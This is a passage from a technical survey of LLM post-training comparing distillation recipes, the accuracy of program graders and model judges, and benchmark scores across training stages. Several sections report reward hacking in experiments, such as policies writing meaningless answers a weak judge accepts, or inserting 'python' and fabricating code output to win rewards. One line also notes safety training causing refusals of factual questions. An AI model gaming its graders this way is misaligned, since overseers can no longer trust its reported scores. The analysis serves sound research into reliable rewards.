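#### MiMo-V2-Flash

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi whose training recipe centres on distillation. The MiMo team describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. To avoid it, the team trained teachers for search, coding, tool use, maths, general reasoning and safety, each with its own RL training.

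Training for several of these specialists used judges. For maths, code and logic, rewards came from both programs and a judge that compared answers with known solutions. For helpfulness and safety, a judge used detailed rubrics and reference answers. Unit tests provided the rewards for agents that fixed bugs in real software. For web pages, a model that can interpret video scored how each page looked and whether it worked, based on a recording of the page in use.

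Distillation doesn't have to replace these rewards. By default, the MiMo team adds a weighted outcome reward to the teacher's signal, so the student can also learn to do better than its teacher. The results compare the student with the best teacher on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9, trained with RL | 94.1 |
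| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6, trained with RL | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0, the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1, the student itself | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7, trained with SFT | 45.4 |

The method preserved the strongest teacher's performance in maths and programming, but in web search the student recovered only about a third of the gap, and in creative writing it got worse. The MiMo team's claim that the method preserves this performance in every domain is therefore too broad. The recipe depends on having a good teacher in each domain, and it seems to have lacked one for creative writing, where no specialist was better than the student to begin with.

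#### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps most of V3.2's training process but replaces the mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten specialists. The student minimizes

L = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_N D_N

where D_i measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from those of specialist *i*, and w_i is that specialist's weight. DeepSeek says that in practice the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the maths specialist for a maths problem.

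The formula can use either the probability of the token the student generated or the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and MiMo-V2-Flash use only the generated token. DeepSeek found that this gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so it uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, which takes more memory and computation.

V4's specialists learned from verifiers and test cases on tasks that are easy to check. On tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also judged answers against rubrics, replacing the single-score reward models DeepSeek had used before. DeepSeek used RL to improve both the model's judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this approach makes the scores robust and requires only a small amount of human labelling.

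V4's judging resembles K2's self-critique and carries the same risk of shared blind spots. However, K2's critic scores the final model's responses throughout the mixed run, while V4's judge is used when the specialists are trained.

#### Later releases

NVIDIA has also moved its larger models towards distillation. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its process previously consisted of consecutive RL stages. NVIDIA now prepares a student with SFT, RL with verifiable rewards and a short distillation warm-up, trains specialist teachers, and then distils from them in repeated rounds. The RL described as using "verifiable rewards" may also have used model judges, as it did in Olmo 3 and K2.

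*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports each teacher's share in one distillation stage. An alignment teacher supplied 30%, three teachers for images and video supplied 20% each, and the remaining 10% anchored the student to its own earlier behaviour. The stage used no verifier. If the alignment teacher learned from preference rewards, as its name suggests, those preferences had the largest single share. The smaller Lightning model was trained without this stage.

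*Micius-Flash* (November 2026) merges four specialists and sends each response to the teacher for its type of task. It compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually and groups the rest together. This takes less compute than DeepSeek's full comparison and gives the student more information than a single token does.

### Three prompts in seven recipes

Suppose a developer has three prompts: a maths problem with a numerical answer, a competition-programming problem and a request for a poem. The table shows what would grade each one after SFT:

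| Model | Maths problem | Programming problem | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | Program, from the start | Test cases, from the start | Judge with a comparison poem, later in the same run |
| Kimi K2 | Known answer | Test cases | K2 itself with rubrics, in the same run |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rules, in the mixed run | Rules, in the mixed run | Judge with a rubric for that prompt, in the mixed run |
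| Nemotron-Cascade | Program, stage 3 | Test cases, stage 4 | Reward model, stage 1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT teacher, stage 3 | Test cases, stage 6 | Preference-trained teacher, stage 3, then judge, stage 4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Program and judge for the specialist, then distillation | Program and judge for the specialist, then distillation | Judge with rubric and reference, then distillation |
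| DeepSeek-V4 | Verifier for the specialist, then distillation | Test cases for the specialist, then distillation | The model itself with a rubric, then distillation |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has no RL stage for maths with written answers, so it uses the maths problem only in distillation, with a teacher model that has had no RL. In Kimi K2, attempts at the same problem train both K2 itself and the critic that will rank the poems.

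Training on poems always depends on a model's judgment, but the effect differs between recipes. In a mixed run, the judge scores every new poem, so the policy can learn to exploit any phrase that the judge overrates. In distillation without an outcome reward, the judge never scores the final model's poems. The student is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, so it gets no reward for finding new ways to exploit a judge. But it will also learn any that the teacher has already learned from its own judge.

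With separate runs, developers also have to decide which specialist should teach each prompt. A request for a sonnet that explains the Pythagorean theorem could go to a maths specialist or a writing specialist, and the two would probably favour different words. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies questions that all such recipes share: which teacher applies, how much it counts, and what to do when teachers disagree. In a mixed run, a developer can have a program check the theorem and a judge score the verse. MiniMax combines the two kinds of reward in this way for poems with a fixed number of lines.

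### Forgetting, shared gains and tuning

Developers cite forgetting as a reason both for combined runs and for separate ones. MiniMax said that one combined run prevents it, and DeepSeek said the same for V3.2. For V4, DeepSeek said that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often occurs in mixed RL. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because mixing can be better than training in sequential stages and still leave the domains competing within each update.

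V4 also has a new architecture, more pretraining and a different judge, so its results don't isolate the effect of the change. The MiMo team compared distillation directly with ordinary RL, and distillation did well, but the comparison covered only maths and programming. It didn't cover writing, where the MiMo student did worse.

MiniMax also expected a mixed run to help the model apply what it learned in one area to another. But training on one task can improve performance on another even when the two aren't in the same run. Wang and colleagues found that preference training improved maths and code scores even though it included no maths or competition-programming prompts, partly because the model learned to write more concisely. The MiMo team found that training on software tasks alone also improved maths and general reasoning.

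The practical case for separate training is easier to verify. Teams can work on specialists in parallel, replace one without retraining the rest, and choose settings for each domain, such as the weak penalty that suited maths in V3.2. However, they have to train, store and run many models to produce one. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4, each with its own SFT and RL, whereas MiniMax trained a single policy and could adjust the mix during training.

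## How accurate program checks and model judges were found to be

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection gives no reward to a correct answer, and a false acceptance rewards a wrong one. Developers and outside researchers have measured both by comparing graders' verdicts with those of people or stronger models. Programs that check maths answers mostly make false rejections. Language models make both kinds of mistake, and RL can make false acceptances more common.

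### Moonshot's spot checks

In the spot checks that Du and colleagues report, Kimi k1.5's score-only grader was about 84.4% accurate and the one that reasons first was 98.5% accurate. In a group of 16 responses, the number DeepSeek used for R1, the expected numbers of wrong labels are

16 × (1 − 0.844) ≈ 2.5

16 × (1 − 0.985) = 0.24

If each mistake were independent, the first grader would label all 16 responses in a group correctly about 7% of the time and the second about 79%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster because the responses all answer the same question and may be hard to compare with the reference for the same reason. Clustered mistakes affect fewer groups but harm each affected group more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit that found a correlation of 0.53 between a program's mistakes on eight responses to the same question.

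Du and colleagues don't say how many responses they checked or how they chose them. If they checked 200, an accuracy of 98.5% means three mistakes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 96% to nearly 100%. Even a sample that small would show that the second grader was better.

They also don't separate false rejections from false acceptances. Suppose half the responses they checked were correct. If every mistake was a false rejection, the better grader rejects 3% of correct answers, and a problem that the policy always gets wrong still earns no reward. If every mistake was a false acceptance, the grader accepts 3% of wrong answers. It would accept at least one of 16 wrong responses about 39% of the time, and the update would make that wrong answer more likely.

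### ByteDance's two verifiers

ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the report on another reasoning model, makes a similar comparison and gives the sample size. Its two graders, which ByteDance calls verifiers, are both language models that compare an answer with a reference. Seed-Verifier follows principles written by people and answers yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before answering, and ByteDance trained it alongside maths problems, treating verification as another task with a right answer.

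| Grader | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 human-labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

ByteDance picked the 456 cases in the last column because Seed-Verifier handled them inconsistently. For example, it might accept 524,288 as equal to 2¹⁹ on one attempt and reject it on the next. Although the results look much like Moonshot's, the 82.7% is Seed-Verifier's score on its hardest cases, and a test chosen this way favours the other grader. On training examples, the two graders differ by less than two points.

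The same grader can thus score over 98% or under 83%, depending on the test cases. Du and colleagues don't describe their test cases, so Kimi's 84.4% could reflect the grader's usual accuracy or a deliberately hard test. ByteDance also made grading easier by rewriting some maths problems to have whole-number answers.

### Programs reject many correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs for checking maths answers. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, which closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each program accepted, using responses from one 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

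| Source of problems | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Verl's program mostly matches strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. At least 98% of the answers each program accepted were correct, but they wrongly rejected some correct answers, such as 45° where the key has π/4. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A program that works well at the start of RL may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

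In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses from a large maths collection, all of which a program had marked wrong. They counted a response as correct if two language models both accepted it. By this test, 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one error.

That figure looks much worse than those in the table because it is a share of rejected answers rather than correct ones. Xu and colleagues generated roughly a million responses, four for each of about 250,000 problems. If the program accepted nearly all the others, its 87,000 false rejections were about 10% of all correct answers, similar to what Huang and colleagues found for maths.

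Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the answer. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the response or the answer key, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Hugging Face's program with 13 judges on 168 hard-to-check answers, and also trained policies with each kind of grader. A strong judge mattered most when the training answers were hard to check, and less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers.

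A program's accuracy also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a manual check that led the developers to drop two programs before training. Hugging Face's program, which they used extensively, could still fail on unusual formats and on problems with several answers. Describing rewards only as "rule-based" therefore omits much of what determines the error rate.

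Program checks can also accept wrong answers. The same audit found a maths checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Unit tests accept wrong answers more often, because a faulty program can pass every test that someone thought to write. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the original tests for a set of short programming tasks accepted about 15% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests made mistakes as well.

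### What happens when a model joins the maths check

A language model can correctly treat 45° as equal to π/4, but it may also accept wrong answers. In a comparison Gupta and Joshi report on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Error rates vary widely between models. In a different test, a maths reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

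Huang and colleagues didn't replace the program entirely. They used a judge only to give rejected answers a second look, which preserved the program's reliable acceptances. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with the program alone and with two different judges added. One was general-verifier, an existing judge trained for this job, and the other was a judge they had fine-tuned themselves. The table gives the best checkpoint from each run:

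| Training data and test | Program only | With general-verifier | With the team's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, average of six maths benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, average of six maths benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model not trained as a judge scored slightly higher still, at 57.3, and added about 26% to the training time. The gain was largest on the science data, where the program had rejected more than half of the correct answers.

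The team's own judge was a fine-tuned version of that 1.5-billion-parameter model. On answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But the fine-tuned judge did worse in RL. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's responses fell, because the policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the judge accepted. The score of 55.6 is from the best checkpoint, before this collapse.

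Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the judge easier to exploit. That can't be true of fine-tuning in general, since general-verifier was also trained as a judge and beat the program in all three comparisons. They also argue for judges that give a verdict without reasoning first, because a misleading response has more chances to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning beforehand. They trained a policy with one such judge, xVerify-3B, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

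This complicates Moonshot's and ByteDance's preference for graders that reason first. ByteDance says the reasoning makes its grader harder to exploit. But xVerify-3B was also larger than the judge that failed and was trained differently, so the two runs don't isolate the effect of reasoning. A large, well-trained judge that reasons may still be safer than a small one that doesn't.

### Why false acceptances usually do more damage

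When a grader's mistakes are random, both kinds mostly slow learning. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the update depends on this difference, not on *a* alone. The MATH-500 error rates give J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the program and J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the language model. If the mistakes were random, a policy could learn from either, but the language model's signal would be a little over half as strong.

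Experiments with random mistakes broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. The tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. In a programming experiment, the final score was 20.8 without mistakes. With J at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

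Real graders' mistakes often follow patterns that a policy can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such patterns into a program that graded sums of decimal numbers. They tracked the policy's true accuracy, which reached about 86% when the grader made no mistakes.

| Built-in mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
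| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts numbers close to the correct answer | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Levels off at about 64% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls below 1% |

After a false rejection, the policy can usually still earn the reward by solving the problem. For example, when the grader rejected English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A false acceptance lets the policy earn the reward without solving the problem. If the grader rewards any response that contains a certain word, then once every response in a group contains it, they all score 1 and the policy has no differences in reward to learn from.

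The harm depended on how the rewarded word changed the rest of the response. Rewarding "Certainly" only made accuracy level off, because a response can open with that word and still contain sound arithmetic. Rewarding "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, instead of doing the arithmetic it had been getting right.

False rejections can still harm training. If a program rejects every correct answer on some topic, the policy can't learn that topic at all. Xu and colleagues measured a milder version of this early in RL. Their program rejected all eight responses to about 50% of questions, but all eight were actually wrong for only about 35%. The other 15% were hard questions that the policy had sometimes solved, and the program's mistakes removed them from training.

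### Does the reference answer explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot differed?

DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because of reward hacking, but Moonshot used a trained model to grade maths. One likely explanation is that Moonshot's grader was given the correct answer to compare against, which made grading easier.

*VerifyBench* (2025) found that model judges were more accurate when they were given the correct answer. When they judged the same responses without it, their accuracy dropped by about 5 to 18 points. Llama 4 Scout fell from 90.0% to 74.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 83.3% to 75.0%.

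The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also measured V3 as a judge without reference answers. V3 scored 84.3% on the reasoning part of RewardBench with one verdict and 89.2% with a vote of six. The 84.3% isn't comparable to the similar figure for Kimi's weaker grader, because a random guess between RewardBench's two responses is right half the time.

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) found that model judges often miss errors in long reasoning when they have no reference answer. Giving the judge a list of typical errors raised its accuracy by up to 11.6%. However, the researchers compiled the list from earlier wrong solutions and the correct answers, so the judge still benefited indirectly from references.

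DeepSeek's practice fits this explanation. The company used V3 to compare responses with reference answers when selecting SFT examples. For R1's first RL round, *DeepSeek-R1* says the company used only problems that rules could grade, so it had less need for a judge. This excluded some problems but made grading errors more predictable. Moonshot instead built a grader for answers that rules handle badly, which let it keep more problems but made errors less predictable.

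But having a reference answer doesn't prevent a judge from being exploited. The judge that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments had one too, and still accepted meaningless text. Moonshot's grader may have been more reliable because it was trained on about 800,000 examples, compared with about 20,000 for the judge that failed. It may also have been exploited to some extent without this being reported, since Du and colleagues give no accuracy from late in the run. To test whether references help, a developer could train the same policy twice with the same judge, once with references and once without. Neither company reports doing this.

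Having a reference answer therefore explains much of the accuracy of Moonshot's grader. But it gives no reason to think a policy couldn't exploit that grader over a long training run, which was DeepSeek's main concern.

### What accuracy on a fixed test set misses

A fixed test measures a grader's accuracy on responses collected in advance, but as RL changes the policy, its responses become less and less like those in the test.

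Rare grading mistakes are especially easy to miss. Suppose a grader always accepts responses that contain a certain odd phrase, and one response in 10,000 contains it. A test of 456 responses has about a 4% chance of including one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run scored 512 responses at every step, so a similar run would produce the phrase about once every 20 steps. Each time, the policy could learn to use it more.

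Egashira and colleagues found that not every rare mistake grows this way. Rare patterns that accompanied wrong answers tended to fade because correct responses earned more reward overall. Those that accompanied correct answers spread more easily, and true accuracy then levelled off.

A grader with a lower overall error rate can even lead to worse results. In one experiment, the grader accepted wrong numbers within a set distance above or below the correct answer. In another, it accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. The second grader produced worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

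A grader can also become less accurate simply because the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which a judge without references caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's wrong answers were more convincing. The test compared different models rather than following one policy through RL, and a judge with a reference might lose less accuracy.

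Fixed tests of judges still have some value. According to Gupta and Joshi, VerifyBench trained policies with judges of different quality. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. If an 81% judge's mistakes were random and evenly split, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would be about 0.62, and the policy should have learned slowly instead of getting worse. The decline suggests that the mistakes followed patterns that accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

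A grader can be easy to fool even when training with it seems to go well. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge caused no visible problem in Huang and colleagues' RL experiment, but simple tricks fooled it in separate tests. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to discover those tricks. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of mistake on the policy's own responses, at the start and at the end of training. Moonshot and ByteDance published neither measurement, so 98.5% and 99.3% are their graders' accuracies on selected cases, not their accuracies after a policy had trained against them.

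## Benchmark scores before and after the judge-rewarded stages

Benchmark scores for the same model at successive checkpoints give a better indication of what the policy learned from a grader than the grader's accuracy does. DeepSeek, the Qwen team, Ai2 and NVIDIA all published such scores from before and after a stage that used preference data or a judge. Chat scores usually rose a lot during that stage, while maths scores changed little. Olmo 3's chat score, however, fell during RL even though a judge supplied some of the rewards.

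Two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, measure how often a judge model picks the policy's responses over those of a fixed baseline model. Programs score the maths, programming and IFEval results. Scores on the two chat benchmarks aren't comparable between reports, because developers use different judges. For example, DeepSeek ran Arena-Hard with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, while NVIDIA used one from April 2024.

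### DeepSeek-R1's intermediate versions

DeepSeek named R1's intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

| Benchmark | Dev1, after the cold start | Dev2, after the first RL round | Dev3, after SFT on 800,000 examples | R1, after the second RL round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
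| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

In the first RL round, programs computed every reward. AIME rose by 15 points. Of the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. In the second round, which added reward models, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. AIME rose by 1.7 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test.

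The reward models scored responses in only the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, so they may not account for the whole gain in chat. DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, but the first round also used programs alone to score responses. If the 1,300 program-only steps changed chat scores by as much as the first round had, the last 400 steps would account for about 20 points on each benchmark (25.5 − 5.7 on AlpacaEval and 16.7 + 3.8 on Arena-Hard). This is a loose estimate, since the second round started from a model that had already learned from about 178,000 general examples and may have responded differently.

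*DeepSeek-R1* describes the final gains in maths and code as marginal, and explains that earlier stages had already included a lot of RL on reasoning. The code gains seem larger than marginal. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, compared with 153 in the first round, and the score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 44.8 to 53.3. No reward model scored code, so these gains probably came from the rewards based on test cases.

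Accuracy on short factual questions in Chinese fell from 66.9 to 63.7 in the second round, while accuracy on a similar English set rose from 24.9 to 30.1. DeepSeek attributes the drop to safety training, which it says caused the model to refuse questions. The timing supports this explanation, since only the second round used the safety reward model.

Supervised examples can raise a benchmark score as much as rewards do. R1-Zero, trained only with program-computed rewards, scored 77.9 on AIME and 24.7 on AlpacaEval. Dev1, trained from the same base model on only a few thousand readable examples, scored 59.0 on AIME and 50.1 on AlpacaEval. Its 25.4-point lead on AlpacaEval is almost exactly what the second RL round later added.

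### Qwen3 lost most of its AIME points before General RL

The Qwen team published these scores for Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After SFT in both modes | After General RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| LiveBench | 68.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
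| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

General RL raised the Arena-Hard score by 4.4 points, and the starting score left little room for a larger gain. The largest gain in the table, 15.1 points, was on ToolUse, the team's own test of whether a model chooses the right tool and fills in its inputs correctly. The team trained the policy to use tools in real software environments and used rules to reward instruction-following, so judges may have contributed little to the gains on ToolUse and IFEval. Their effect is most likely to show in the Arena-Hard score.

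Over the last two stages, AIME scores fell by 2.4 points and LiveCodeBench scores by 2.7. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to solve hard problems. The developers accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. But 1.9 of the 2.4 AIME points were lost during SFT, before General RL began, so judged rewards can't have caused that part. The conjecture is also about which tasks the model trained on, not how its responses were graded. If General RL included few maths problems, the model could have lost some skill through lack of practice, regardless of how its chat responses were graded.

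The remaining half-point may not be a real change. Ettinger and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks three times on 14 models to measure how much a model's scores vary between runs. The average standard deviation was 0.54 points on AIME 2024, 0.29 on LiveCodeBench, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.24 on AlpacaEval. The Qwen team's setup differed, but half a point on AIME is within this noise, while the 1.5-point drop on LiveCodeBench is harder to dismiss. These figures don't include variation from repeating the training, which few developers can afford to measure.

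With reasoning switched off, General RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and barely changed the LiveCodeBench score. The loss therefore occurred only with long reasoning, the focus of the second stage.

### Olmo 3's chat score fell with a judge in the mix

These scores are for the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, including the extended RL run that produced Olmo 3.1. IFBench is a test like IFEval but with different kinds of requirements.

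| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |

DPO raised Think's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, although no judge had rated the preference pairs. In RL, a judge graded responses to about a fifth of the prompts, yet the score fell by 4.4 points in the first 750 steps and by another 5.1 in the extended run. These two drops returned it to its level after SFT. Ettinger and colleagues note the second drop as an exception, since most scores improved or held steady in the extended run.

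The instruction checkers may have caused AlpacaEval's decline at 32B, since IFBench nearly doubled over the same steps. They also seemed to cause a decline in Ai2's 7B experiment. The mix of tasks that had kept AlpacaEval high at 7B didn't prevent the decline at 32B, though it may have made it less steep.

The training judge and the benchmark's judge may also have scored responses differently. Qwen3 32B scored the chat responses in training under Ai2's instructions, while AlpacaEval has its own judging setup. A policy could improve under one and decline under the other. Ai2 released its training logs, so outsiders can check whether the chat reward kept rising while AlpacaEval scores fell.

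Some scores change a lot without an obvious cause in the rewards. Olmo 3's average on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6 during the extended run, although safety was not one of the four kinds of task in its RL.

### Nemotron-Cascade puts preferences first

NVIDIA published scores after every stage of Nemotron-Cascade. The table covers the 8B model that can answer with or without reasoning. The IFEval scores come from answers without reasoning, and all other scores come from answers with reasoning.

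| Benchmark | SFT | Preference RL | Instruction RL | Maths RL | Code RL | Software RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

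The preference stage raised the Arena-Hard score by 20.1 points, which then fell by only 2.2 points over the next four stages. The preference stage also raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, compared with 4.1 points from the stage that trained on competition programming.

If more concise reasoning explains the gain in code, as Wang and colleagues believe, the reward model's preferences may have contributed little to it. The preference stage capped responses at 12,000 tokens. When a response hit the cap before the reasoning was finished, the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score. A verifier with the same cap would also have pushed the policy to finish sooner. The maths stage, where a program grades the answers, begins with a phase designed to shorten overlong reasoning.

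A judge also supplied most of the rewards in the last stage, in which the policy repairs bugs in real software. Wang and colleagues asked another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether each repair was equivalent to one written by a person, and used the probability of a "yes" as the reward. This avoided the need for a separate software environment for each problem, which running every repair would have required. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which runs tests on the repaired software, rose from 31.6 to 37.2. Because that score depends on tests, the gain is better evidence than any of the chat scores that a policy can learn a real skill from a judge's rewards.

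Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on code repairs graded by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Nemotron-Cascade 2 then solved 44.3% of SWE-bench problems, up from 41.9%, when it wrote repairs from files already selected for it. Less of the improvement carried over when it worked as an agent that explores the software itself, where its score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%.

### How much the order matters

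IFEval scores fell in the two preference-only stages, by 20.7 points in Nemotron-Cascade's preference RL and 3.3 in Olmo 3's DPO. They rose in the stages that combined program-checked and model-judged rewards, by 5.2 points for R1, 6.6 for Qwen3 and 8.4 in Olmo 3's first 750 steps. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 directly rewarded following checkable instructions, which probably explains their gains, but DeepSeek lists no such reward for R1.

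According to Wang and colleagues, their reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with strict requirements. For example, if a user asks for a summary in under 300 words, a 350-word summary may still seem more helpful. They also suspect that some prompts in their preference data overlap with those in IFEval, which would have brought this conflict directly into the test.

Wang and colleagues chose to start with preferences after experimenting with other orders. They originally put maths and code before the preference stage, but changed the order because preference training raised the model's starting level in maths and reduced the number of steps the maths stage needed. They also tried putting instruction RL before preference RL and got much worse results. They give no scores for either discarded order, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

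Three months later, Yang and colleagues successfully put instruction-following RL first. Their model scored 83.1 on IFBench after that stage and 82.9 at the end of training, six stages later. They say they changed the order because better SFT data and more complex RL tasks had altered the model's behavior.

The newer preference stage was shorter, penalized drift, and trained the model only with reasoning switched on. Yang and colleagues found that training with reasoning both on and off improved some scores but badly damaged instruction-following. Mixing the modes can't fully explain that damage, because an 8B version of the first Nemotron-Cascade that always reasons lost 20.8 points on IFEval in its preference stage.

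Ettinger and colleagues found that RL improved Olmo 3 more after DPO than directly after SFT, which adds some support for early preference training. But later stages can undo the gain in chat. Olmo 3 lost everything DPO had added on AlpacaEval, while Nemotron-Cascade kept most of its gain on Arena-Hard. R1 and Qwen3 finished with preference rewards and ended at their highest chat scores, but neither developer published a run with the stages in another order.

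### When judges set both the reward and the score

A chat score can rise because the answers have improved or because they have moved closer to what language-model judges tend to score highly. These two causes are hardest to separate for R1, because V3 labelled R1's preference pairs using Arena-Hard's judging instructions. Arena-Hard uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, which removes the effect of V3's peculiarities but not the effect of the shared instructions.

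AlpacaEval uses different instructions from Arena-Hard, and R1's score rose even more on it. R1 therefore didn't just adapt to the wording of Arena-Hard's prompt, but it could still have learned to write in ways that most language-model judges score highly, such as sounding confident. AlpacaEval's length correction accounts for only one of these, writing longer answers.

NVIDIA's rewards were less closely tied to Arena-Hard. Public datasets of human preferences helped train the first Nemotron-Cascade's reward model. Nemotron-Cascade 2's preference data includes votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, which also supplied Arena-Hard's prompts, so the training data and the benchmark reflect the interests of similar users.

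Wang and colleagues also scored some checkpoints on a version of Arena-Hard that tries to separate a response's content from its style. After one preference run, the 8B model scored 91.0 without the style correction and 89.4 with it, so style seems to account for little of the final score. But they give no corrected score for the SFT model, so style might still account for a larger part of the 20-point gain.

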